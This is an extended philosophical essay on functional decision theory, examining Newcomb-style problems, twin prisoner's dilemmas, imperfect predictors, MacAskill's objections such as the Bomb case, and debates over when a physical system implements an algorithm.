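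The second is true here by stipulation, but it requires more than it seems to, because the inputs have to match as well as the functions. Carlsmith imagines that you see a light indicating that your copy has already chosen, while your copy sees no such light. Some people would take the light as a reason to defect, so you can no longer assume that the copy's choice will match yours. If the only difference were the color of your hats, you could probably ignore it.

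Nobody disputes the third premise, and the fourth is the compatibilist view, which a causal decision theorist can accept. Soares and Levinstein argue directly from there that the agent controls her twin's output. She is free to cooperate or defect, so she controls the output of her algorithm, and her twin runs the same algorithm. This seems fair if "the output" means the mathematical result, because there is only one of those. But the twin's hand is a different hand from hers, and getting from the result to that hand requires the fifth premise. Most of the dispute is about that premise and the sixth.

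### Correlation, common cause or influence

Perhaps all this is just a complicated way of describing a common cause. The heir's character leads to her choice, and either it also led to the old man's prediction or some earlier state of the family led to both her character and the prediction. Two calculators on Earth also share a lot of history.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example of two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Given the same sum, both calculators show 7336. A shared history can explain how two systems came to compute the same function, but the explanation of why both show 7336 rather than some other number has to include the sum itself.

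Still, the objection is partly right. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for the causal agent, her predisposition is a common cause of the act and the prediction. Their graph for the functional agent has much the same shape, with the function in place of the predisposition. The graphs differ in where the agent intervenes. She can't now change the predisposition she had decades ago, but the function's output has no date, and her deliberation is one of the processes that compute it. So it is misleading to say that her act influences the box, since both depend on the output. Nothing travels back in time, and the heir has exactly as much influence on her twin as her twin has on her.

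A causal decision theorist might accept this kind of dependence. Schwarz discusses the possibility in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, and thinks Cian Dorr has made a strong case that in a deterministic world the past counterfactually depends on the present. A theory that evaluates acts by such counterfactuals could then agree with Ahmed about bets on the past. Ahmed makes the terminological objection that a theory built on a non-causal relation doesn't deserve the name "causal".

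An agent can also have purely causal reasons to take one box. Suppose the predictor works by running a perfect simulation, and the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it. Carlsmith replies that this works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real one gets. If she cares only about herself, she has no reason to take one box, and two selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma will still defect.

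### Reasoning from an impossible output

The fifth premise is a counterpossible, and on the standard account every counterpossible is true. Schwarz points out that the way mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions doesn't help either. They suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction and stop. Anything follows from a contradiction, so by that standard, if functional decision theory in fact recommends one box, it is true that the opaque box would contain a round square if the theory had recommended two.

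Using probabilities doesn't solve this problem. An agent who supposes the false output is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the output is false. She would then be certain of inconsistent claims, so her degrees of belief would violate the laws of probability. This also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adopt James Joyce's foundational theorem for causal decision theory, since the theorem requires degrees of belief that obey these laws.

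The best reply is that the agent doesn't have to draw every consequence of her supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her reasoning to working with notes on scratch paper. She changes one entry and follows the arrows from it, and because no arrow leads to a contradiction such as a round square, she never reaches one. But this method requires a way to determine where the arrows go. Pearl explained how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for logical arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

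In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critic argues that the problem has no solution. If the predictor's algorithm is only similar to the agent's, he thinks there is no fact about what it would have output in the impossible world where hers gave a different answer. The obvious repair is to use statistics and ask how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm takes one box, but this can lead to a choice that functional decision theory was meant to avoid. Suppose the predictor looks only for a gene that goes with taking both boxes. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so under the repaired theory she should take one box.

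One could count only the statistical links between the agent's algorithm and other algorithms, which would exclude a gene because it isn't an algorithm. The critic then imagines an algorithm that checks for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. She would again give up smoking for no benefit.

This problem is serious when two algorithms only resemble each other, but much less so when they compute the same function. The critic exempts algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated. If the heir's great-grandfather computed f for x, she doesn't need to know how some other function would have changed, because f(x) occurs twice in her description of the world and she puts the same value in both places.

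Even so, substitution doesn't settle what she should hold fixed. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may assume that her function's outputs for other problems stay the same. If the heir supposes that her function's output is to take one box, can she also suppose that its output for breakfast is still toast? If not, she might choose a box because of what the supposition implies about breakfast. Presumably she can hold breakfast fixed, but the theory as stated doesn't explain why.

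### Rational choices and useful dispositions

The sixth premise is about what rationality is, and critics who dispute it often accept much of what the theory says about the facts. Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

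A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never write to someone he knows will refuse. Schwarz answered that he had always meant blackmailers who are very reliable but fallible. The Bomb case, in which functional decision theory recommends taking a box that visibly contains a bomb, also requires a fallible predictor. So the examples that are most awkward for the theory depend on a predictor who can be wrong.

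In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends having them. If he follows it, he gives up his happiness to secure an existence he already has. An agent in his position who follows causal decision theory stays childless and has a much better life.

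Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such cases that agents who follow their theory usually end up richer, and that a parent would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed it. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* grants that being disposed to refuse blackmail may be beneficial, but says that once the letter arrives, the rational choice is to pay. It also points out that one can invent a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

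Yudkowsky and Soares would call that predictor unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and they know of no fair problem where an agent following their theory loses. But as Schwarz says, a causal decision theorist will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Whether the problem counts as fair depends on which kind of dependence matters, which was the original question, and the fact that functional agents get rich doesn't settle it.

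Schwarz suggests getting the good results another way, by changing what agents care about. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each clone cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. A causal agent can therefore stay silent. Evolution may well have produced cooperative people this way, but it doesn't help two copies who are selfish.

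### Carlsmith's whiteboards

Carlsmith's case for acausal control rests on a thought experiment in which two selfish copies of one program are in identical rooms, far apart, each with a whiteboard. If you are one of the copies, you can make words appear on the other's whiteboard by writing them on yours. If someone offers you ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards different, you'll fail, however whimsical you try to be. Carlsmith concludes that you control what your copy writes in every way that matters in practice, and that it would be crazy to defect against your copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

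Carlsmith extends the point to the past. Suppose the copying took place on Monday and you choose on Friday. Monday's state and the rules by which it develops already determine what you'll do. The usual argument against free will is that you can't control Monday's state or the rules, so you can't control your choice either. Carlsmith reverses this argument. He holds that you do control your choice, and since only one choice is compatible with Monday's state and the rules, you in some sense control what they lead to. Whatever you choose on Friday, it will always have been true that Monday's state led to that choice, so you can't change what it leads to in the way you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice.

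Carlsmith finds this a kind of magic. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a set of comments addressed to him, attributes that impression to a faulty framing. The idea becomes less strange if you think of yourself as the program rather than as one of the two machines running it. On that view, you are writing on both whiteboards, so you don't have to reach across the distance between them.

An evidential decision theorist can accept nearly all of this without believing in shared algorithms. She cooperates because her copy's choice is certain to match hers. She doesn't need to suppose a function gives an impossible output, or decide whether the two machines run the same algorithm. She would also cooperate with an alien whose thinking was nothing like hers, provided she knew its choice would match hers.

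The drawback of this simplicity is that she also pays the termite blackmailer. Carlsmith takes such objections seriously but doubts that the smoking lesion is as clear a case as it looks. He imagines living through it a million times for practice, in a population where half the people have the lesion, and deciding never to smoke. If the correlation holds, he is born without the lesion every time. It would then look as though his choice did control the lesion, and refraining from smoking would no longer seem so silly. If the correlation breaks down, it was never the kind that supports control.

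Carlsmith uses the same test on Newcomb's problem. You play with toy money as often as you like, changing your mind at the last moment or choosing by the number of letters in a sentence. If the box is always full when you take it alone and empty when you don't, you'll soon feel that you decide what is in it, and you'll know to take it alone when the money is real. Carlsmith admits that this works best with very detailed predictions. Two people with slightly different minds might always make the same choice when a million dollars is at stake, but soon make different ones when they choose by counting letters.

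## Predictors whose model of the agent is only approximate

The great-grandfather in the attic story had only a rough model of his heir's character, not her decision function, and predictions like his fail one time in five. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that when a predictor's model is imperfect, the link between prediction and choice is "weakened, but not eliminated". They reason that a calculator that might occasionally go wrong is still a good guide to what another calculator will show for the same sum.

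That is true, but it concerns evidence, and an agent who follows their theory is supposed to ignore mere evidence, such as the calculators' matching colours. Soares and Levinstein do not resolve this difficulty either. Their agent cooperates with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm, reasoning just as she would about an exact copy. They grant that a full theory would need a notion of similarity between algorithms, but they leave it to future work. It therefore remains open how much influence is left when the model is only roughly right.

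### Putting a number on the dependence

Suppose the agent's algorithm outputs "one box", and let a be the probability that the predictor expects one box. Then suppose it outputs "both", and let b be the probability that he expects one box in that case. The degree of dependence is

d = a − b.

d is 1 for a predictor who computes the agent's function without error, and 0 for one who would make the same guess whatever the algorithm's output. This definition of d uses the troublesome kind of supposition, in which the agent sets the output and follows the arrows from it. If it used ordinary conditional probabilities instead, d would measure how much she learns about the prediction from her choice, which is what an evidential decision theorist cares about.

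With the usual sums, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth b × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive when d is above 0.001. The threshold is just the sure sum divided by the prize. It is the same for the psychological twins, since their payoffs match.

If the predictor is equally reliable about both choices, with accuracy q, then a is q, b is 1 − q and d is 2q − 1. That exceeds 0.001 when q exceeds 0.5005, the figure Lewis found. If such a predictor is 80% accurate, d is 0.6 and the heir does $599,000 better by leaving the $1,000 behind.

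But this assumes that all of the old man's success came from tracking her algorithm. Suppose instead that he had an exact model of her with probability r and otherwise guessed. The guesses add the same amount to a as to b, so they cancel, and d equals r. For example, say three quarters of people in her position take one box, r is 0.2, and he assumed one box whenever he lacked a model. He is right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of the time, as before, but d is now only 0.2. That is still two hundred times what she needs, so under functional decision theory the heir should take one box, which is worth $1,000,000 against $801,000 for both.

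### Two predictors who are both right 99% of the time

In a more extreme case, the dependence disappears. Two predictors work in a population where 99% of people take one box. The copier runs an exact copy of each person's algorithm, but a random fault reverses 1% of his results. The optimist guesses "one box" for everyone without examining them.

| | Copier | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 99% | 99% |
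| Expects one box, if the output is "one box" | 0.99 | 1 |
| Expects one box, if the output is "both" | 0.01 | 1 |
| Degree of dependence d | 0.98 | 0 |
| Worth of one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Worth of both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who faces the copier should take one box, and an agent who faces the optimist should take both. Evidential decision theorists agree about the optimist, since taking both boxes is no evidence that he guessed "both". So on either theory, the predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

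The comparison also helps with an objection that Yudkowsky and Soares consider. An agent who follows functional decision theory knows that she will take one box, so she is already 99% certain that the box is full. The objection is that she should then take the extra $1,000 as well. She should if the predictor is the optimist. With the copier, she is nearly as sure that the box is full, but her confidence comes from what her algorithm outputs, so when she imagines a different output she has to imagine a different prediction.

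How a predictor's errors are distributed across the agent's options also matters. In Soares and Levinstein's version of the Damascus story, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. They say that little is lost if Death is only a nearly perfect predictor. That holds if he is equally good at finding people in both cities. With a 1% failure rate, staying is worth $10 and fleeing is worth $9, so the agent stays, as she would against a perfect predictor. But if Death misses 1% of those who stay and 2% of those who flee, fleeing is worth $19, so she should flee.

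### Predicting from a passport

The optimist is easy to dismiss because he never catches anyone who takes both boxes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes predictors that are harder to dismiss. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and one predictor goes by nationality. Another knows how the agent chose on earlier occasions. A third has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave it. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or has anything like a representation of it. MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory will treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. Most ways of predicting people are like this, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes in most Newcomb problems,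 although the appeal of taking one was supposed to be a reason for believing it.

Suppose half the population is Scottish and half is English, and that 99% of the Scots take one box while 99% of the English take both. A predictor who reads passports is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. Unlike the optimist's record, his matches the copier's even when we break it down by choice. But if the heir's algorithm had given a different output, her passport, and therefore his prediction, would have been the same, so d is 0.

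An evidential decision theorist who had forgotten her nationality would take one box, because she would expect $990,000 from taking one and $11,000 from taking both. Once she remembers that she is English, she takes both, because that one box is empty for every English person, including the few who take only that box.

Several people in the discussion under MacAskill's essay said that taking both boxes is the right answer in this case. One, who works at MIRI, suggested asking whether the predictor is using features you can control by deciding. Another pointed to how easy it is to make the predictor wrong. A Scot can always make the passport reader wrong by taking both boxes, but a predictor who simulates the agent will nearly always have foreseen that choice.

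MacAskill had anticipated this answer. He thinks it gives up much of the theory's motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes his predictions. That may describe many people's first reaction. But the usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Here, among both the Scots and the English, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

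Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, thinks the passport case may be less clear-cut. He imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale that helps explain why a particular Scot takes both boxes. If her reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too. He adds that a 10% shift might not change the prediction. That depends on the predictor's rule. A predictor who assumes that every Scot does what most Scots do won't change his guess, but one who guesses "one box" with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box will change that probability by 0.1, which is a hundred times the threshold.

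With a million dollars set against a thousand, it would be enough if slightly more than one Scot in a thousand reasoned as she does. An agent who treats a small d as zero can therefore get the wrong answer, and she needs to know which correlations contribute to d at all.

### Does the recommendation jump?

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory requires a sharp line where there isn't one. Suppose a process S, like the lesion, both gives people a tendency to take one box and causes the money to be there. Under the theory, the chooser should take both boxes. Now suppose S causes the money to be there through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will lead the chooser to take one box, and puts the money in for that reason. Under the theory, the chooser should now presumably take one box. But this agent could be more or less sophisticated, down to someone who has no idea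 what he is doing. Alternatively, S itself could become slightly more complicated and agent-like in each of a long series of cases. Somewhere along either series, a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation, and MacAskill finds that very hard to believe.

Demski and others replied that every theory of this type has such jumps. A traveller comparing two hotels will switch at some point when a price rises by one cent, and a causal decision theorist who is unsure of the causal structure will also switch at some exact level of confidence.

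The formula for d supports them. When d is 0.0009, taking both boxes is better by $100, and when d is 0.0011, taking one is better by $100. The better act switches abruptly at a point in between, but the two acts are worth the same there and their values change gradually around it, so an agent who ends up slightly on the wrong side loses very little.

This answers the objection only if d rises gradually. It does if the series varies the probability that the predictor is running the agent's function. But each onlooker in MacAskill's series is a definite mechanism, and Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence for systems that compute the *same* function. A given onlooker either computes the agent's function or doesn't. On that definition, d would go from 0 to nearly 1 in a single step, and the difference in value between the two choices would change by nearly a million dollars, which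 is the kind of jump MacAskill complains about.

A commenter argued that the onlooker makes no difference, because S still comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. This seems right if the onlooker only has to check for S. But if he has to work out how a person with S would reason about the two boxes, he is doing part of her computation, and it isn't clear what d should be.

A predictor's rate of agreement with the agent doesn't determine whether its answer would have been different if hers had been. Suppose the predictor's program gives the same answer as the agent's on 99% of all decision problems. That alone doesn't justify setting d at 0.98, as for the copier. The copier computes her function and then suffers a random fault, whereas this predictor computes a different function, which also has a fixed output for the problem in front of her. A crude rule such as "people take whatever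 is worth most" might agree with her on 99% of ordinary choices because ordinary choices are easy. The critic in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* thinks that nothing determines whether the rule's answer would have been different if hers had been.

### Which correlations count

One defender of functional decision theory has suggested approaching the question as a designer would, by imagining that you are choosing the source code of an agent who will later meet a predictor. The prediction depends on the agent, in the relevant sense, to the extent that it rests on correlations that your choice of code can't break. If 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour, you can break the correlation for your agent by writing a program that takes both boxes whatever colour its eyes are. But if the predictor watches what the agent does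 and infers how it decides, you can't break the link, because the predictor will be watching whatever program you wrote.

This criterion gives the expected answer about passports and allows for degrees. Its inventor thought it was needed because a predictor who only watches the agent doesn't compute her function, and so falls outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

Another defender replied that the original definition already covers such predictors. Suppose the predictor has seen the agent play a hundred earlier games and predicts that she will take one box if she did so in more than half of them. He doesn't compute her function, but she computed it in each of those games. If its output had been different, his records and his prediction would have been different too, as with the scribe who watches the calculator in Paris.

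The same reply describes a way to exploit this predictor. The agent takes one box in slightly more than half of her games and both boxes in the rest, so the opaque box is always full and she averages almost $1,000,500 a game. But an agent who can do this isn't giving one output for one input, since she takes her own record into account. In game 101, d is 0 if she imagines a different output for that game only, because the earlier hundred stay as they were, and 1 if she imagines playing differently in general. As with Schwarz's question about breakfast, the definition doesn't specify which of the two she should imagine. The inventor of the designer's criterion answered similarly that an agent who is free to change her strategy shouldn't regard these predictions as depending on her choice.

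The designer's criterion has a different weakness, which is that people don't choose their own source code. A causal decision theorist will agree that a designer should build an agent who takes one box, because the designer's choice causes the predictor to fill that box. But the heir in the attic didn't design herself, so the criterion may pick out the right correlations without giving her a reason to act on them.

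There is also an argument that even a weak predictor's success must depend on a copy of the agent. If the agent can foresee the predictor's guess, she learns nothing more about it from her choice, so from her point of view the two are uncorrelated. If she can't foresee it, he must know something about her that she doesn't, perhaps because he has watched her make similar decisions, in which case earlier runs of her algorithm explain his success. The argument works well for a predictor who uses her passport, since she knows her own nationality, but it fails for one who uses a gene, because he can learn something from a blood sample that she doesn't know about herself, without anything having run her algorithm.

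An agent could perhaps find d by trial. MacAskill calls functional decision theory a promissory note until somebody explains where the arrows in its graph come from. Demski points out in his comments that causal decision theory also takes its graph as given. He suspects that a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. Carlsmith's practice runs with toy money are similar. An agent who varied her choices would soon notice that the passport reader's guesses never changed with them and that the copier's nearly always did. But Carlsmith admits that his trials work best when the predictions are very detailed. Against a rough model, trials might show a d near 0, though d could be different for the choice she cares about.

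### Players who can see how similar they are

Earlier work had shown that players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's complete source code. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors instead let each player see only one number, which indicates how similar the two players are. They prove that this is enough to support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. In their experiments, agents learned to cooperate using simple machine-learning methods.

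Suppose both players have the policy "cooperate if the number shows that we are nearly alike, and otherwise defect". If one player switched to always defecting, the two would be less alike, the number would show this, and the other player would defect too. So neither gains by switching.

A causal decision theorist can accept every step of this, because the choice of policy affects the number, the number affects what the other player does, and no step requires supposing that a function gives an impossible output. However, the reasoning applies to players who choose their policies before they see the number. If a causal agent has already seen a reassuring number and can still choose freely, she will defect, because her act no longer changes anything the other player sees. The result shows that a rough measure of similarity can support cooperation, but it doesn't determine the heir's d.

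A program can be almost identical to the agent's as text and still have d = −1. An example is a copy of her program with one line added at the end that reverses the answer. An agent who faces this twin should defect and collect $1,001,000, because the twin will then cooperate.

### When the agent can see that the prediction failed

In all of these cases the agent doesn't know whether the prediction about her was correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent who does. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, it can be stopped only if the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but with probability 0.0009 she predicts payment from someone who would refuse.

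A functional agent compares losing $1,000 for certain, if her algorithm pays, with losing $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, if it refuses. The second loss averages $900, so she refuses. She refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay.

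Here d is the difference that her output makes to the probability of receiving the letter, and it equals 1 minus the error rate. Refusing this blackmailer is the better policy only when d is above 0.999, whereas in Newcomb's problem almost any dependence is enough to justify leaving the thousand.

MacAskill's Bomb case is an extreme version of the same structure. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in Left, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you. She meant to put a bomb in Left if you were going to take Right, and to leave Left empty if you were going to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Nobody else is left in the universe, and no prediction about you will ever matter again.

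Under functional decision theory, you should take Left. If your algorithm outputs "Right", you lose $100, but if it outputs "Left", you burn to death only if the predictor errs, which has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of happening. Even if burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the expected loss is a trillionth of a dollar. Right would be the better policy only if the death were worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

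MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this rule, when you are certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. You know that Left means burning and Right means losing $100, so you should not need to calculate probabilities.

Demski, of MIRI, answers that functional decision theory evaluates a choice by the odds that define the problem, before anyone sees the outcome. On this view, the person looking at the bomb has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favor, and losing doesn't make the bet foolish. Demski compared calling it foolish to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. He also argued that MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs rules out good bets. Suppose a predictor offers you two dollars to one on a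 fair coin, with no way to enforce payment, and pays when you win only if she predicts that you would pay when you lose. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you will refuse to pay after losing, because paying gains you nothing by then, and so she never pays you when you win.

Both sides agree that d is very close to 1 here. But d describes how predictions go across all the cases that could have arisen, and the person facing the bomb knows she is in the case where the prediction failed. Whatever influence her decision had over the predictor in general, it didn't keep the bomb out of the box. That is why MacAskill's objection is strong. The gambling comparison doesn't answer it, because a gambler who has lost usually can't take back his stake, whereas she can still take Right. The objection doesn't apply to the heir in the attic, who can't see into the opaque box.

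The description of the case doesn't say what the simulated person saw, which could change the answer even for a functional agent. A commenter considered both possibilities. If the simulated person saw no bomb, the predictor learned what you do when Left looks safe. Your response to a visible bomb is the output for a different input, which the predictor never computed, so you can take Right without making your other self worse off. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. A selfish person might then take Right, reasoning that her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, but that taking Left will kill her if she isn't. Before looking, though, the same person would have wanted to bind herself to take Left.

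Another commenter attributed some of the horror to the extreme numbers. He thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death, even with no predictor involved. He proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Guaranteed Payoffs still implies taking Right in that version, but taking Left seems less mad.

The tiny error rate is also hard to believe. Suppose the predictor might have been a fraud who would have planted the bomb and written the note whatever the agent was going to do. Elsewhere Yudkowsky and Soares value the loss of a life at $1,000,000. At that value, a functional agent takes Left only if she thought the chance of fraud was below one in ten thousand before she saw the bomb, and otherwise she pays the $100.

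## When a physical process counts as carrying out an algorithm

The copier's degree of dependence d was 0.98 only because the example stated that he runs an exact copy of each person's algorithm. MacAskill thinks that if you found the copier's machine without a manual, no amount of inspecting its wires and switches would settle which algorithm it ran.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where you would expect none and omits it where you would expect one. If you enter 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if people in that country use a minus sign to mark positive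 numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

MacAskill concludes that these are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how someone interprets their inputs and outputs. The same would hold for a predictor who simulates the heir. She should take one box if we interpret him as having run her algorithm, and both if we interpret him as having run a different one. If the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, functional decision theory does not determine how many boxes she should take, even when the predictor is perfect.

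### Does the notation matter?

This conclusion seems too strong for the calculators. If the foreign machine adds and then reverses the sign, its result is −(6288 + 1048). Anyone who supposes the sum were 7337 must also suppose its negative were −7337. So the foreign display depends on the sum under both interpretations, even though the two machines run the same algorithm under only one of them.

Similarly, suppose the predictor's machine lights a lamp when the heir's algorithm yields "one box", and the lit lamp triggers a mechanism that puts the million in the box. The lit lamp will still fill the box even if somebody interprets it as "both boxes", so the heir should still take one box.

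MacAskill expects his problem to affect any account of dependence between algorithms, even different algorithms. His case is stronger when the inputs are also open to interpretation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions a system that performs either the logical operation AND or OR, depending on what uses its output. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes OR.

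AND and OR are different functions, but negating the inputs and the output turns one into the other. An agent who knows this can translate a supposition about one into a supposition about the other. Negation is a trivial translation, but a complicated enough one might connect her algorithm to almost anything. Deciding how elaborate a translation to allow is the old problem of where to draw the arrows of logical dependence.

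### Rocks and pails of water

Philosophers worried about elaborate translations long before functional decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the worry to Ian Hinckfuss, who imagined a pail of water in which so much happens among the molecules that, if we label the events suitably, they might briefly run a human being's program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton (a machine that steps through a finite set of states by fixed rules) that has no inputs or outputs. John Searle argued in 1992 that whether an object computes something depends on how an observer interprets it.

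A rock warming in the morning sun illustrates Putnam's argument. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0", and T+1 and T+3 as "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like a device that keeps switching between two states. With enough labels, we could match any sequence.

If these arguments work, every rock in the great-grandfather's garden also ran the heir's algorithm, and it means nothing to say that a system runs a particular algorithm. They are therefore called triviality arguments.

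David Chalmers replied that an implementation must match what the algorithm would have done from other states and with other inputs, as well as the sequence that actually occurred. If the rock had been at T in the evening, it would have cooled instead of moving on to T+1. Chalmers also requires that one state cause the next, but the rock warms because of the sun. Finally, he requires that separate parts of the algorithm correspond to separate parts of the machine.

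Jack Copeland also objected that the labels in these arguments are chosen after the fact, to fit what the rock did. This matters for predictors because the great-grandfather had to fill the box before the heir chose. Once she had chosen, someone could devise a code in which the weather of the year he died represents her choice, but he couldn't have used that code to predict it.

So Chalmers's reply works for the rock but not for the foreign calculator, which responds correctly to every sum you could enter, whichever way we read its minus sign. The gate also passes the test as both AND and OR. The counterfactual requirement eliminates most of the absurd interpretations, but it can leave more than one interpretation.

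MacAskill fears that even a few extra interpretations would do harm. Suppose some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's algorithm. When the agent imagined a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy too, and this could affect her choice for no good reason. Chalmers's requirement would exclude the match if it covered only what the economy actually did. But if the economy would also have followed the algorithm on other inputs, it isn't so clear that she should ignore it.

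### Demski's answer to MacAskill

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski agrees that it is a serious obstacle if an account of computation implies that every physical process carries out many algorithms. He says a successful account should not imply this, but he denies that the problem is unique to functional decision theory.

His main reason is that, for other purposes, he needs facts about which computations are running. For example, whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on the computation it carries out rather than what it is made of. Someone who thinks there are no such facts can't hold a computational theory of the mind. He also needs these facts to reason about uncertainty over which observer one is.

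He also points out that Bayesians already accept some indeterminacy, since they don't think the world determines which probabilities should represent a decision problem. Suppositions about a different output could be subjective in the same way. He grants that extra indeterminacy is still a drawback.

The argument from suffering will persuade only people who already think that minds are computations, which Searle, for example, does not. More people could accept the comparison with probabilities, but it makes acausal influence less objective than its defenders usually suggest. Two heirs could agree on every physical fact about the old man and his notes, disagree about what depends on their output, and so make different choices without either being mistaken.

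### Matching up to a bounded error

Chalmers's requirement is also too strict for the attic, because neither a brain nor a page of notes is likely to match an algorithm exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) works out what it means for a simple causal model to be nearly right about a complicated system. In its main example, the climate of the Pacific, the detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The simple model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and another for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable.

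A map, τ, takes each detailed state to a simple one. To test the simple model, change the winds in the detailed model and get a simple description of the resulting temperatures by two routes:

1. Use the detailed model to calculate the new temperatures, then apply τ to simplify them.
2. Simplify the change in the winds first, then use the simple model to calculate the result.

If the two routes always agree, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one, a notion that Beckers and Halpern had defined in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). If they can disagree, but never by more than α, it is an approximate abstraction with error α. In symbols, for every permitted intervention i and every background condition u,

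distance( τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, i′) ) ≤ α,

where L is the detailed model, H is the simple one, and u′ and i′ are the simplified versions of u and i.

Intervening tests more than whether two records match. A rock's temperature might match an automaton's states one morning, but the two routes would soon disagree if somebody put the rock in a fridge. The framework also restricts which interventions count. In an ideal gas, for example, it may not make sense to change the temperature while holding pressure and volume constant.

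For the heir, the detailed model would describe her body, and the simple one would be her algorithm. Let the distance be 0 if both routes lead to the same choice of boxes and 1 if they don't. The worst-case version is then useless, because α is 1 if her hand slips in even one background condition. Beckers and colleagues also give a version that averages over background conditions. If her hand departs from her algorithm 5% of the time, whatever the algorithm outputs, α is 0.05 on this version.

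They use a similar average for interventions that could happen in several ways. You could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody expects a heater with a fan to do that, so that case should have little weight in the average.

This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a body approximately carries out an algorithm, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, because it measures how good a map is only once somebody has chosen the map and the distance. One map makes addition an exact abstraction of the foreign calculator, and another does the same for addition followed by a change of sign. Beckers and colleagues also leave the distance open, because people care about different features of a system. Someone who only wants to know which boxes the heir takes, for example, can ignore how she reasons.

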